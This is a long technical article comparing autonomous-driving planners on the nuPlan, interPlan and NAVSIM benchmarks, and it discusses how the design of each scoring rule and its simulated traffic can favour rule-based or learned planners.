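PDM-Open has the best open-loop score and the worst closed-loop score of the five. It is a small network modelled on the blind planner that had done well on nuScenes. It receives 120 m of the centreline, with one point per metre, and the car's positions, speeds and accelerations over the past two seconds, but no information about other road users.

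On nuScenes, where plans cover three seconds, the ego state was nearly enough to predict the human's path, but nuPlan plans cover eight. At 10 m/s on a bend of 200 m radius, a plan that goes straight is about 2 m off after three seconds and about 16 m off after eight, which is nuPlan's limit for a miss. A network given the centreline only has to estimate how far along it the human will get, which the ego state usually predicts well. Without the centreline, it would have to guess the bend from the car's recent turning. Dauner and colleagues show a scenario in which PDM-Open mainly follows the centreline, while GC-PGP and UrbanDriver, which received similar route information and also saw the traffic, stray so far that they score zero.

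A blind planner can appear to respond to traffic in open loop. When the human brakes for a queue of cars, the planner can't see the queue, but a moment later its input shows the car slowing down, and it plans to keep slowing down. Its plan misses the start of the braking but gets most of the rest right. In closed loop no human brakes first, so the car drives into the queue and scores 0 for the whole scenario. The planner uses the car's own deceleration as a shortcut, like the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example.

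PDM-Open's errors also compound in simulation, as they do for other planners trained only on recordings. The IDM planner takes its path from the map and recalculates its acceleration from the current gap at each step, so an earlier mistake has little effect on its next decision. Its open-loop score is low because its speeds differ from the human's, which counts as an error even when the speed is safe.

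### How PDM-Closed chooses a plan

PDM-Closed builds on the IDM planner. Instead of driving one path at one speed, it considers several options and picks the best by simulating each of them. Dauner and colleagues describe the steps:

1. **Centreline.** The planner finds the shortest sequence of lanes along the given route and takes its centreline.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts where other road users will be over the next eight seconds, assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. To save time, it considers only the nearest 50 vehicles, 25 pedestrians, 10 bicycles and 50 stationary objects. Red lights count as obstacles.
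3. **Proposals.** It combines three paths (the centreline and lines 1 m to either side) with five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit), which makes 15 proposals. For each one, IDM works out the car's speed over the next four seconds.
4. **Simulation.** It runs every proposal through a faster copy of nuPlan's own controller and bicycle model, which gives the motion that the benchmark's simulator would produce from that plan.
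5. **Scoring.** It grades each simulated motion with a function that closely resembles nuPlan's closed-loop score.
6. **Selection.** It picks the proposal with the highest grade and extends it to eight seconds with the same IDM settings. If even this plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

The team also chose more aggressive IDM settings to favour progress. The maximum acceleration is 1.5 m/s² instead of 1, and δ is 10 instead of 4, which lets the car accelerate almost fully until it is close to the speed limit. In the earlier empty-road example, this version accelerates at 1.3 m/s² instead of 0.6.

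The grading step uses nuPlan's penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic, and its weights for time to collision, progress and comfort. It leaves out two parts of the official score. One is the speed limit check, which is unnecessary because no proposal has a target speed above the limit. The other is the "making progress" penalty, which compares the car with the human driver, whose drive isn't available to the planner. For the same reason, the planner measures each proposal's progress against the best proposal that incurs no penalty.

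In an invented example, a parked van sticks out into the lane, so that the car would hit it if it stayed on the centreline but would get past if it drove 1 m to the left. IDM treats the van as the vehicle ahead, so the centred proposals stop behind it after 12 m, while the fastest proposal on the left covers 40 m. If all the proposals are safe and comfortable, the left-hand one gets (5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 1.0 and the best centred one gets (5 × 0.3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.71, so the car moves left and passes. If passing would bring the car within 0.95 seconds of hitting another in the next lane, the left-hand proposal loses its 5 points for time to collision and drops to 0.58, so the car waits behind the van.

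This procedure scored 92–93 in closed loop, about 16 points more than the IDM planner. Its open-loop score rose only from 38 to 42.

### PDM-Hybrid and the six seconds nobody drives

PDM-Closed would have lost many points on the open-loop score, which made up a third of the competition total. The winning entry avoided this by using one part of its plan to score well in open loop and another to score well in closed loop.

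nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the remaining six affect only the open-loop score. They affect it strongly because the final displacement and heading errors, which carry half the weight, depend only on the plan at 3, 5 and 8 seconds, and the other two errors also tend to be largest towards the end.

PDM-Hybrid keeps the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and adjusts the rest with a network almost identical to PDM-Open. This network also takes PDM-Closed's plan as input and has learned how far the human's path usually departs from it. The adjustment doubles the open-loop score from PDM-Closed's 42 to 84, and the closed-loop scores stay at 92–93.

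The learned part contributes nothing to the driving, as the team's own figures confirm. The version that won the competition took its correction from an improved GC-PGP instead of the small network. On its own, this improved GC-PGP scored 84 in open loop and 49 and 50 in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues report that PDM-Hybrid's three scores were the same with either network, although the small one cut the time needed to compute a plan from 172 to 96 milliseconds.

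So one planner can score high on both open-loop and closed-loop tests even if its open-loop score has no connection to how the car drives. The two scores measure different things, and a plan can satisfy both if it is long enough to include a part the car never drives.

The winning entry followed the rules. The competition asked for an eight-second plan and based a third of the score on how closely it matched a human driver's. The organisers inspected the code of the leading entries before naming the winners. The team described its design openly and used it as evidence that the open-loop and closed-loop scores are misaligned.

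### The competition result

The entry finished ahead of 24 competitors. Karnchanachari and colleagues published the scores of the top four, where "CS Tu" is the Tübingen team:

| Team | Approach | OLS | CLS, non-reactive | CLS, reactive | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CS Tu | Rules with a learned correction | 82.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 89.5 |
| AutoHorizon | Network with an optimiser | 85.2 | 89.0 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
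| Pegasus | Network with a collision check | 87.6 | 81.7 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| AID | Network with a game-theoretic planner | 84.0 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 82.9 |

The winner had the best closed-loop scores and the lowest open-loop score of the four. It led AutoHorizon by only 2 points, so the correction to the later waypoints decided the competition. If PDM-Closed had entered without that correction and scored 42 in open loop, as it did on the validation scenarios, its average would have been about 76, behind the other three teams, even though its closed-loop scores would still have been the highest.

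Its closed-loop advantage came from obeying rules. With non-reactive traffic, it scored 100 for staying in the drivable area, 100 for driving direction and 99.7 for speed limits, against AutoHorizon's 99.0, 98.8 and 96.0. It also caused fewer collisions, scoring 98.8 against 96.3. The two teams were level on progress, and the winner's comfort score was the lowest of the four. A planner whose paths stay within 1 m of the centreline and whose target speed never exceeds the limit gets several of these marks almost automatically.

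The score had little room left above it. Dauner and colleagues compared PDM-Hybrid with a replay of the human's own drive on the validation scenarios with non-reactive traffic:

| Part of the closed-loop score | PDM-Hybrid | Human drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At-fault collisions | 98 | 99 |
| Drivable area | 100 | 98 |
| Driving direction | 100 | 99 |
| Making progress | 99 | 100 |
| Time to collision | 93 | 94 |
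| Progress | 92 | 99 |
| Speed limit | 100 | 97 |
| Comfort | 95 | 99 |

The planner beats the human on three parts of the score, all about obeying rules. It falls furthest behind on progress, which compares it with a human who often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that keeps to the limit can't get full marks. Some of the remaining collisions are also artefacts, because nuPlan contains only the road users that the recording car could see. When the simulated car is somewhere else, a vehicle can appear directly in front of it.

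These near-human scores come from 15-second drives with perfect perception, graded on the eight qualities in the table, so they don't show that the planner drives as well as a person.

### Whether the rules generalise or the planner contains the test

The result can be read as evidence that rule-based planning is good and that learned planning had not caught up. The IDM planner supports this most directly because it uses nothing from nuPlan's scoring rule. With a formula from 2000 and six hand-set numbers, it beat GC-PGP by about 20 points in closed loop. PDM-Closed's rules also performed well on drives the team had never seen, with scores of 93 on the secret test drives and 92–93 on the validation set.

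Learned planners depended heavily on where their training data came from. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities. With non-reactive traffic, it scored 57 in Las Vegas, 49 in Boston, 39 in Pittsburgh and 23 in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. They did not run the IDM planner city by city, but it uses a fixed formula and gets its path and speed limit from the map, so it needs no retraining for a new city.

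The case for this reading has weak points. In the organisers' tests, the IDM planner beat UrbanDriver by only 5 points with non-reactive traffic and 9 with reactive traffic. The organisers also suspected that reactive traffic gave it an unfair advantage, since IDM controls those cars too. A replay of the human's own drive scores poorly with reactive traffic. AutoHorizon, which used an optimiser to refine a network's plan, came within 5 points of the winner in closed loop. Karnchanachari and colleagues concluded from the competition that learned planners need further processing to drive in closed loop, and that combining the two approaches worked best.

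The other reading is that PDM-Closed did well because it contains a copy of the test. Before every decision, it runs 15 candidate plans through a reproduction of the benchmark's simulator, scores them using most of the benchmark's scoring rule with the same weights, and submits the highest-scoring one. The planner's description and its 16-point gap over the IDM planner both support this reading, though some of the gap may come from the extra paths and faster acceleration. The same scorer later became the basis of PDMS, the main score in NAVSIM.

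Karnchanachari and colleagues describe comparing candidate plans with a cost function as the classical approach to planning. They add that a cost function that captures human-like driving is hard to write, and that many projects spend enormous effort tuning one. The nuPlan organisers had already written the cost function and published it with its weights, so PDM-Closed did not have to solve the hardest part of classical planning, which is deciding what good driving is.

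Whether that matters depends on how good the organisers' definition is. A planner should check whether its plan would hit a pedestrian or leave the road, but PDM-Closed also inherits the gaps in the definition. For instance, the benchmark score doesn't penalise the ego vehicle when another car hits it from behind. PDM-Closed's own scorer also counts only at-fault collisions, so it doesn't directly penalise braking that causes a rear-end collision.

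The IDM planner's score of 76 is good evidence that simple rules can handle most of nuPlan's scenarios. The rise from 76 to 93 is evidence that searching over a few options helps, but it probably overstates how much the search would help on a differently designed test.

### What the planner cannot do

One of the three limits the team named is that PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, because its paths run at most 1 m from the centreline of the route it started with. nuPlan's score penalises this only slightly, but the organisers' results suggest that it can be a disadvantage. In scenarios where the human was changing lane, with non-reactive traffic, the IDM planner, which also keeps to one centreline, scored 61 and UrbanDriver scored 81. This was one of only three scenario types out of 14 in which UrbanDriver did better than IDM.

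Another limit is nuPlan's perfect perception, on which PDM-Closed's forecast and collision checks depend. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic noise to the sizes and positions of road users, UrbanDriver's score with reactive traffic fell only from 67 to 64. But they did not remove road users or add false ones, and they did not test a rule-based planner. A planner that computes its distance to the car ahead from a single measurement may well be more sensitive to such errors than a network trained on many examples.

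The team tested the planner in only one simulator. The closest thing to a second test is PDM-Lite, a related planner in the CARLA simulator. It did well on short routes under a scoring rule that it did not copy, but special rules for some traffic situations helped it.

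## Whether nuPlan's simulated traffic favoured rule-based planners, 2024–2026

In its reactive test, nuPlan controls every vehicle except the planner's own with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same formula that sets the speed of the IDM planner and of PDM-Closed. Karnchanachari and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these shared assumptions may give the IDM planner an "unfair advantage". If so, some of the evidence for rule-based planning results from how the test simulates traffic.

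### How the simulated cars drive

Each simulated car starts with the position and speed it had in the recording and then follows the centreline of its lane. At every step, the software finds the nearest object that could cross the car's path and puts the gap into the formula. It leaves out cars in the next lane, which causes problems where two lanes merge. Karnchanachari and colleagues suggest stretching the outline of each road user in proportion to its speed, so that a merging car's outline enters the other driver's path sooner.

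nuPlan's developers had hoped to use learned drivers for the simulated traffic. They tried LaneGCN, a traffic-forecasting network, but it predicted each car separately and sometimes made two cars collide. It also behaved unrealistically once the scene no longer resembled the recording, and it was too slow to control many cars.

nuPlan's own results give the suspicion only partial support. When the organisers switched from non-reactive to reactive traffic, the IDM planner gained 3 points and UrbanDriver, the imitation network, lost 1. The difference was larger where the ego vehicle follows another car in its lane, with the IDM planner rising from 77 to 91 and UrbanDriver from 77 to 82. But reactive traffic also helped a planner that has nothing in common with IDM. The benchmark's "simple planner", which drives straight ahead at a constant speed unless it is going too fast, gained 5 points.

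The simulated traffic is a weaker explanation for the competition scores. The winner also had the best closed-loop score with non-reactive traffic, where no simulated car uses IDM, and it scored almost no higher with reactive traffic. Pegasus and AID, two teams that relied mainly on networks, each scored about 3 points higher with reactive traffic.

### Why the recorded human drive scores 80

The human drives recorded in nuPlan score strangely low in the reactive test. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed them on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan validation scenarios, the drives scored 93.5 with non-reactive traffic but only 80.3 with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1 in the same two tests.

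A replay is a poor substitute for a human driver, because the software steers the car along the recorded path at the recorded speed whatever happens around it. This works in non-reactive traffic, where the other cars also repeat their recorded movements. In reactive traffic, the other cars start from the same positions but then follow the formula. Suppose the human drove 12 m behind another car at the same speed, and the simulated version of that car brakes at 2 m/s² where the real one did not. The replayed car hits it after about 3.5 seconds. The software counts the collision as the ego vehicle's fault and scores the scenario 0.

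The component scores fit this explanation. When IDM traffic replaced the recorded traffic, the collision score for the replay of the human's drive fell from 98.8 to 85.6, while its route completion stayed at 99.0. The extra collisions alone would reduce a score of 93.5 to about 81. A human driver would have braked, so PDM-Closed's 12-point lead over the replay is not evidence that it drives better than a human. The replay's low score mostly reflects how far IDM traffic departs from the recorded traffic.

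Planners that imitate humans also lost points in reactive traffic, although they can see the other cars and respond to them. Diffusion-Planner fell from 89.6 in non-reactive traffic to 82.7 in reactive traffic, and PlanTF, another imitation network, fell from 84.6 to 76.1. PlanTF's collision grade rose by a point, but its route completion dropped from 90.7 to 77.2. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that these networks, which learned from recorded traffic, struggle to adapt to IDM cars. The rule-based PDM-Closed already led Diffusion-Planner by 3.2 points in non-reactive traffic, and reactive traffic widened that lead to 9.4.

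### Simulated drivers that learned from recordings

Two research groups replaced the IDM cars with learned ones in late 2025. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) used SMART, a network that had done well in Waymo's 2024 competition for simulated traffic. Every half second, SMART chooses each car's next short movement from a set of 1,024, roughly as a language model generates text. The researchers trained it on nuPlan recordings and had it always choose the most probable movement, which makes a test repeatable but probably also makes the simulated drivers more uniform than real ones.

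They then ran the published versions of 14 planners, to avoid differences from retraining. Nearly all scored lower in SMART traffic than in IDM traffic, and the ranking changed. Imitation planners' scores fell in simple scenarios, and rule-based planners' scores fell in harder ones that required more interaction. Many planners nevertheless did better at lane changes and turns. IDM cars don't react to a vehicle trying to merge from the next lane, while SMART cars can. Planners trained in closed loop drove best and most consistently.

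*nuPlan-R* uses a different kind of learned driver, a diffusion model, which produces movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. To save time, the model controls only the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and direction. The other cars replay their recorded movements.

The study tested eight planners and the human replay on two sets of scenarios. Test14-Random is a general sample of the 14 competition types. Test14-Hard contains 280 scenarios, 20 from each type. According to Hagedorn and colleagues, these were the ones where PDM-Closed scored lowest.

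| Planner | Type | Random, IDM traffic | Random, learned traffic | Hard, IDM traffic | Hard, learned traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human replay | Recording | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 72.42 | 70.75 | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 91.29 | 90.48 | 76.07 | 67.44 |
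| GC-PGP | Learned | 56.46 | 59.79 | 42.80 | 46.13 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 60.92 | 66.19 | 49.06 | 55.71 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 68.64 | 66.28 | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |

The replay's score rises by 18 points on Test14-Random, which supports the view that IDM traffic had lowered it. Every rule-based planner loses points. Four of the five learned planners gain, but RasterModel falls on both sets. The paper's summary of "clear performance improvements" for learned planners does not mention this exception.

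On Test14-Random, PDM-Closed loses only one point and still ranks first, but its lead over Diffusion-Planner shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.2. On ordinary scenarios, then, the IDM traffic had raised the rule-based planner's score slightly and lowered the best learned planners' scores by 5 or 6 points.

On Test14-Hard, PDM-Closed drops by 8 points and falls behind both Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF. This ranking needs some caution, because the team that developed PlanTF also built Test14-Hard, choosing scenarios where PDM-Closed did badly. A set of Diffusion-Planner's worst scenarios might well produce the opposite order. The choice of scenarios doesn't explain the 8-point drop, though, because unusually bad results on a set of scenarios are partly bad luck, and a planner's score should tend to recover when the traffic changes.

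nuPlan-R also reports how many scenarios each planner passed with every core part of the score above 0.5. On Test14-Hard in learned traffic, PDM-Closed passed 47%, Diffusion-Planner 65% and PlanTF 67%, against 79% for the human replay.

### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies found that IDM traffic distorts the comparison between planners and that rule-based planners lose most in hard scenarios. In everyday driving, their results differ for imitation planners, which lost points in simple scenarios with SMART traffic but mostly gained points on Test14-Random with nuPlan-R's traffic.

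One likely cause is that the replayed cars in nuPlan-R keep much of the scene close to the original recording, which suits planners trained on such recordings. When SMART controls all the vehicles, the scene can move further from a planner's training data. The cause remains uncertain because the two studies also used different planners and scenarios, and nuPlan-R didn't include SMART among the traffic models it compared.

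If an IDM planner has an advantage among IDM cars, an imitation planner may have one among learned cars that imitate the same kind of recordings. Diffusion-Planner is built on the same type of network as nuPlan-R's simulated drivers. A reasonable reply is that simulated traffic should behave like people, because a real car will drive among people. In nuPlan-R's own test, the paths of its learned cars were about as varied as the recorded ones (0.987 against 0.988 on a measure of diversity), while IDM's were less varied (0.841). But the comparison included replayed cars, which made a good match easier. Familiarity with the traffic also can't fully explain the imitation planners' results, since they lost points in SMART traffic too.

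Some researchers now test planners in several kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a planner that combines planning with predicting other drivers' behaviour, and tests it in non-reactive, IDM and SMART traffic.

### Scenarios that require a lane change

Better traffic doesn't help if the scenarios hardly require the planner to deal with it. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, looked for difficult cases in Val14 by collecting the 51 scenarios where PDM-Closed scored below 60. This is close to how Test14-Hard came about, and most of what they found had little to do with difficult driving:

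- In 20 scenarios the simulation itself failed. The car started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object appeared directly in front of it.
- In 8, an IDM car did something unsafe, such as running a red light.
- In 13, the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line.
- In 6, it hit a pedestrian who was following the recording and could not react.
- In 4, it collided at a merge because the IDM car in the other lane did not react to it.

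IDM traffic therefore lowered PDM-Closed's score too, but only slightly, since 12 of the 1,118 scenarios can reduce the average by at most about one point.

Hallgarten and colleagues found no case in which the planner had to negotiate a lane change. They then checked every lane-change scenario where PDM-Closed scored below 90. The human had changed lanes in these recordings, but a planner could follow the route without doing so.

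The researchers built their own benchmark, interPlan, from 80 edited nuPlan scenarios. Five situations have ten scenarios each: roadworks, an accident site, people stepping into the road, a parked vehicle the car can squeeze past, and a parked vehicle it can pass only by using the oncoming lane. The other 30 require lane changes in light, medium or heavy traffic. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, and others only once it has moved over completely. The score includes the share of required lane changes that the planner made, and a planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0. The researchers tested planners that had not been trained on the edited scenarios.

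| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan | Reached the required lane (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 0 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 77 | 31 | 0 |
| IDM with MOBIL | Rules, including when to change lane | 75 | 31 | 52 |
| DTPP | Learned costs for sampled paths | 73 | 25 | 33 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, blind to traffic | 54 | 25 | 40 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 30 |
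| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 | 17 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 | 30 |

Every planner scored far lower than on Val14. DTPP was the only one to score any points at accident sites. PDM-Closed passed one of the ten parked vehicles that blocked the lane, the one with no oncoming traffic. PDM-Open also passed it, but only because it failed to follow a curve and happened to miss the vehicle.

PDM-Closed had the best score, 42, but never reached the required lane. It earned 62 points at each traffic density just by staying in its own lane safely and comfortably. IDM with MOBIL, an older rule for deciding when to change lanes, reached the required lane in about half of the scenarios but averaged only 54 because it sometimes collided or left the road. The designers wrote the score to reward lane changes, yet it ranked a planner that cannot change lanes above one that can. The scores are also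 coarse, since each scenario counts for 10 points within its type.

PDM-Closed also scored lower than the plain IDM planner when people stepped into the road (48 against 66). Hallgarten and colleagues blame PDM-Closed's short look-ahead. In two scenarios, a collision was already unavoidable when the pedestrian came within range, and in another the car swerved past the pedestrians at high speed instead of stopping.

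The learned planners usually failed in cruder ways. UrbanDriver, GameFormer and PDM-Open often crashed or left the road, and GC-PGP often stopped and did not start again. Hagedorn and colleagues later saw a similar pattern when they ran interPlan's lane-change scenarios in SMART traffic. All the planners reached their limits, but the learned ones failed suddenly while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic driving.

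Hallgarten and colleagues got their best score, 53, by combining the two approaches. A language model, Llama-7B, chose a behaviour such as "merge left" once per second, and PDM-Closed turned that choice into a path. Replacing Llama-7B with GPT-3.5 lowered the score to 40, below that of PDM-Closed alone.

### Learned planners catch up on the original test

By 2025, learned planners had nearly matched the nuPlan scores of rule-based planners. PLUTO, an imitation planner that uses PDM-Closed's scorer to choose among its plans, scored 92.6 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, close to PDM-Closed's 92.8. CaRL scored almost as high without any rule-based planner, with 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. The best earlier purely learned planner, Diffusion-Planner, scored 89.6 and 82.7.

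CaRL learned by trial and error over 500 million simulated steps. At each step it earned a reward for the share of the route it had just covered, reduced by penalties for faults such as speeding. A collision ended the drive, so the planner could earn no further reward. nuPlan's scenarios run for 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early, so Jaeger and colleagues added a small reward for every step without a crash to give the planner a reason to keep driving safely. The finished network has about 2 million adjustable weights and takes 14 milliseconds to produce a plan, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed.

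This result undermines the idea that planners need hand-written rules to do well in closed loop. It also suggests that the earlier weakness of learned planners came from imitation learning, since CaRL performed almost as well when the traffic became reactive. Hagedorn and colleagues found that closed-loop training gave the best and steadiest driving, which is consistent with this explanation.

CaRL's nuPlan score is weaker evidence that it drives well elsewhere. PDM-Closed contains a copy of the benchmark's simulator and most of its scoring rule, and CaRL has a similar advantage because it was trained in the simulator that tests it. Jaeger and colleagues also chose a reward whose maximum coincides with the best possible benchmark score, and they have not tested CaRL in a town missing from its training data. Val14 also leaves very little room to separate good planners, because PDM-Closed,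 PLUTO and CaRL all score within about 2 points of the human replay in non-reactive traffic.

### Rules tied to the recorded drive

Closed-loop scoring rules can also favour a type of planner, regardless of how the traffic behaves. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that compare the car with the recorded human driver, such as how closely it follows the human's path. A replay of the human's drive satisfies such rules perfectly by definition, while a planner that picks a different but equally safe path loses points.

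The researchers work at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They used Waymax, a simulator for Waymo's recorded scenes, rather than nuPlan. Their planner, W-SQP, has no trained parts. It searches ten times per second for the best three-second plan under nine families of driving rules, penalising safety violations more heavily than traffic, comfort or efficiency violations.

On 150 scenarios, W-SQP complied with the two rules tied to the recorded drive on average 10.1 percentage points worse than a replay of the human drive did. On the 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the recording, it was 0.04 points worse. An overall average would have made W-SQP look like a worse driver, even though nearly all of the difference came from its not driving where the human drove.

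The study evaluates its authors' own controller, so they had an interest in showing that its lost points didn't matter. The average of −0.04 also hides real losses. W-SQP was 2.9 points worse at keeping off surfaces where cars can't drive, 2.3 points worse at obeying speed limits and 2.1 points worse at staying within the drivable area, mainly in scenarios where it moved furthest from the human's path. The controller also uses the recorded human drive as a weak guide, and one of its own rules keeps it near that path, which no planner on a real road could do. This may partly explain its good results on the other rules.

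nuPlan's closed-loop score has rules of this kind too, such as the progress grade, which compares the planner with a human who was often speeding. When Jaeger and colleagues tested PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic, its progress grade of 92 cost it about 2.5 of the 100 points. This rule therefore works slightly against PDM-Closed.

Hajieghrary and colleagues argue that scoring rules tied to the recording partly explain the score changes in the two studies of learned traffic. They reason that the more the other cars react, the harder it is to follow the human's drive, so planners lose points for departing from it. That fits the poor score that a replay of the human's drive received in IDM traffic. It does not fit nuPlan-R, where the human's drive became easier to follow when learned drivers replaced IDM, and the replay scored 94. How closely the simulated drivers resemble the recorded ones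 seems to matter more than how much they react.

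## NAVSIM and whether an offline score can predict driving, 2024–2026

nuPlan can simulate a drive but has no camera images for places the recording car never went, and nuScenes has real images but no way to drive. In *NAVSIM* (2024), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues combined parts of both. Their benchmark gives a planner the real sensor data from one recorded moment and takes a single four-second plan from it. The software then simulates that plan among road users that replay their recorded movements. The team, which included the designers of PDM-Closed, wanted a test that costs as little as an open-loop test but agrees better with closed-loop driving than displacement error does.

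### Filtering out the easy moments

NAVSIM's data come from OpenScene, a reduced version of nuPlan's recordings with 120 hours of driving at two frames per second. Most of this driving is easy. A planner that keeps its current speed and heading scored 79 out of 100 across the full data, and the recorded human drive scored 91. The team therefore removed every moment where constant motion scored above 80. They also removed moments where the human scored below 80, because these often contain labelling errors, such as badly placed outlines around vehicles. This left about 103,000 moments for training and 12,000 for a test set called navtest.

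On the filtered data, constant motion scored 22 and the human drive 95. The team picked the moments using those same two scores, so the large change was bound to go in that direction. A blind planner that was not used in the filtering is a better check on how hard the remaining moments are.

NAVSIM also derives the turn command from the lane map, so the command doesn't reveal part of the human driver's future path as it did on nuScenes.

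### How PDMS grades a plan

The planner sees the recorded moment once. A controller and a bicycle model, as in nuPlan, then move the car along the plan for four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, and the planner cannot revise anything on the way. The grade is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

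| Part | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NC | No at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | Drivable area | 0 if the car leaves it, otherwise 1 |
| EP | Progress | Distance along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover, at most 1 |
| TTC | Time to collision | 0 if the car ever comes too close to a collision at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
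| C | Comfort | 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds fixed limits, otherwise 1 |

Suppose PDM-Closed could safely cover 30 m. One plan stays in its lane and drives smoothly but covers only 12 m, so its progress grade is 0.4 and it scores 1 × 1 × (5 × 0.4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.75. Another plan covers the full 30 m just as smoothly but cuts a corner and leaves the road, so it scores 1 × 0 × 12/12 = 0. If the human drove 28 m, the second plan could easily have the lower displacement error, because it might end within 2 m of the human while the first ends 16 m short.

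The example also shows how little PDMS penalizes caution. A car that stands still on a clear road gets no points for progress but keeps the rest, so it scores 7/12, or 58 out of 100. The same car would score 0 on nuPlan's closed-loop score, which has a penalty for making almost no progress that PDMS lacks.

Measuring progress against PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that goes further than people do, also lets a planner outscore the human by covering more ground. The human drive scores 94.8 on navtest, so a perfect copy of it would not get full marks. Almost all of the missing points come from its progress grade of 87.5, since (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2) / 12 is 0.948. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports 95.5, slightly above the human drive.

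The weights are the ones PDM-Closed uses. They seem to matter little for ranking strong planners, since the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM challenge kept their places when the team weighted the three graded qualities equally.

### What a blind planner scores

*NAVSIM* tested a small network that receives only the car's speed, acceleration and turn command, alongside planners from the CARLA and nuScenes communities.

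| Planner | Drivable area | Progress | PDMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant motion | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Blind network | 77.3 | 62.8 | 65.6 |
| Latent TransFuser (cameras) | 92.8 | 79.0 | 83.8 |
| TransFuser (cameras and lidar) | 92.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| UniAD (cameras) | 91.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 |
| Human drive | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

A blind network matched the best camera planners on nuScenes, but on NAVSIM it scores 18 points below TransFuser and leaves the road in 23% of moments, compared with 7% for TransFuser. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, re-ran released versions of both planners and got 0.664 for the blind network and 0.839 for TransFuser, exactly the averages over three training runs on NAVSIM's own leaderboard. The scoring involves no randomness, so the match confirms that the results are reproducible, unlike CARLA's.

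A score of 66 is still high for a planner that can't see the road. It is about 70% of the way from the constant-motion score to TransFuser's. The filter only removes moments that a planner could solve by holding its speed and heading, and the blind network also receives the car's acceleration and the turn command. If the human driver has already begun to brake or turn, the network can probably continue the manoeuvre, as PDM-Open did in nuPlan's open-loop test.

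On NAVSIM, camera planners rely on the ego state much less than they did on nuScenes. TransFuser scored 81.8 without speed and acceleration as inputs, and between 83.3 and 84.4 with the full inputs.

The results also changed which designs looked good. UniAD and PARA-Drive, a related planner that scored 84.0, were developed in the competition on nuScenes, but neither beat TransFuser, a planner from the CARLA community. PARA-Drive took three days to train on 80 GPUs, while TransFuser took one day on one GPU.

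### Version 2 and the synthetic second stage

In the first version of NAVSIM, a planner always starts from where a human put the car, so the score, PDMS, does not measure recovery from mistakes. PDMS also does not penalize running red lights or driving against traffic. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems in version 2.

The new score is the Extended PDMS, or EPDMS:

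$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

DDC penalises driving in the wrong direction, and TLC penalises running a red light. LK grades lane keeping, and two comfort grades, HC and EC, replace the old one. The score ignores any fault the human driver also committed at the same moment. For example, a planner loses no points for briefly using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle if the human did the same. This avoids penalising sensible manoeuvres, but Cao and colleagues admit it may also excuse real failures, because human driving isn't always safe.

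The extra grades reduce the weight of progress in the average from 5/12 to 5/16. The slow plan's score in the example rises from 75 to 81, and the stationary car's from 58 to 69, if they pass all the new checks.

The larger change is a second stage of planning, which works as follows:

1. Before any planner takes the test, the software picks positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. They lie every 0.5 m to the side, up to 2 m, and every 5 m along the road, within the range a car could reach by braking or accelerating at 4 m/s².
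2. It gives each position a plausible heading and recent motion, taken from a similar human drive, and discards positions where the car would already be breaking a rule.
3. It renders camera images for each position with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft coloured blobs.
4. The planner plans from the recorded moment, and the software simulates and grades that plan.
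5. The planner then plans from every synthetic position, and the software grades those plans too.
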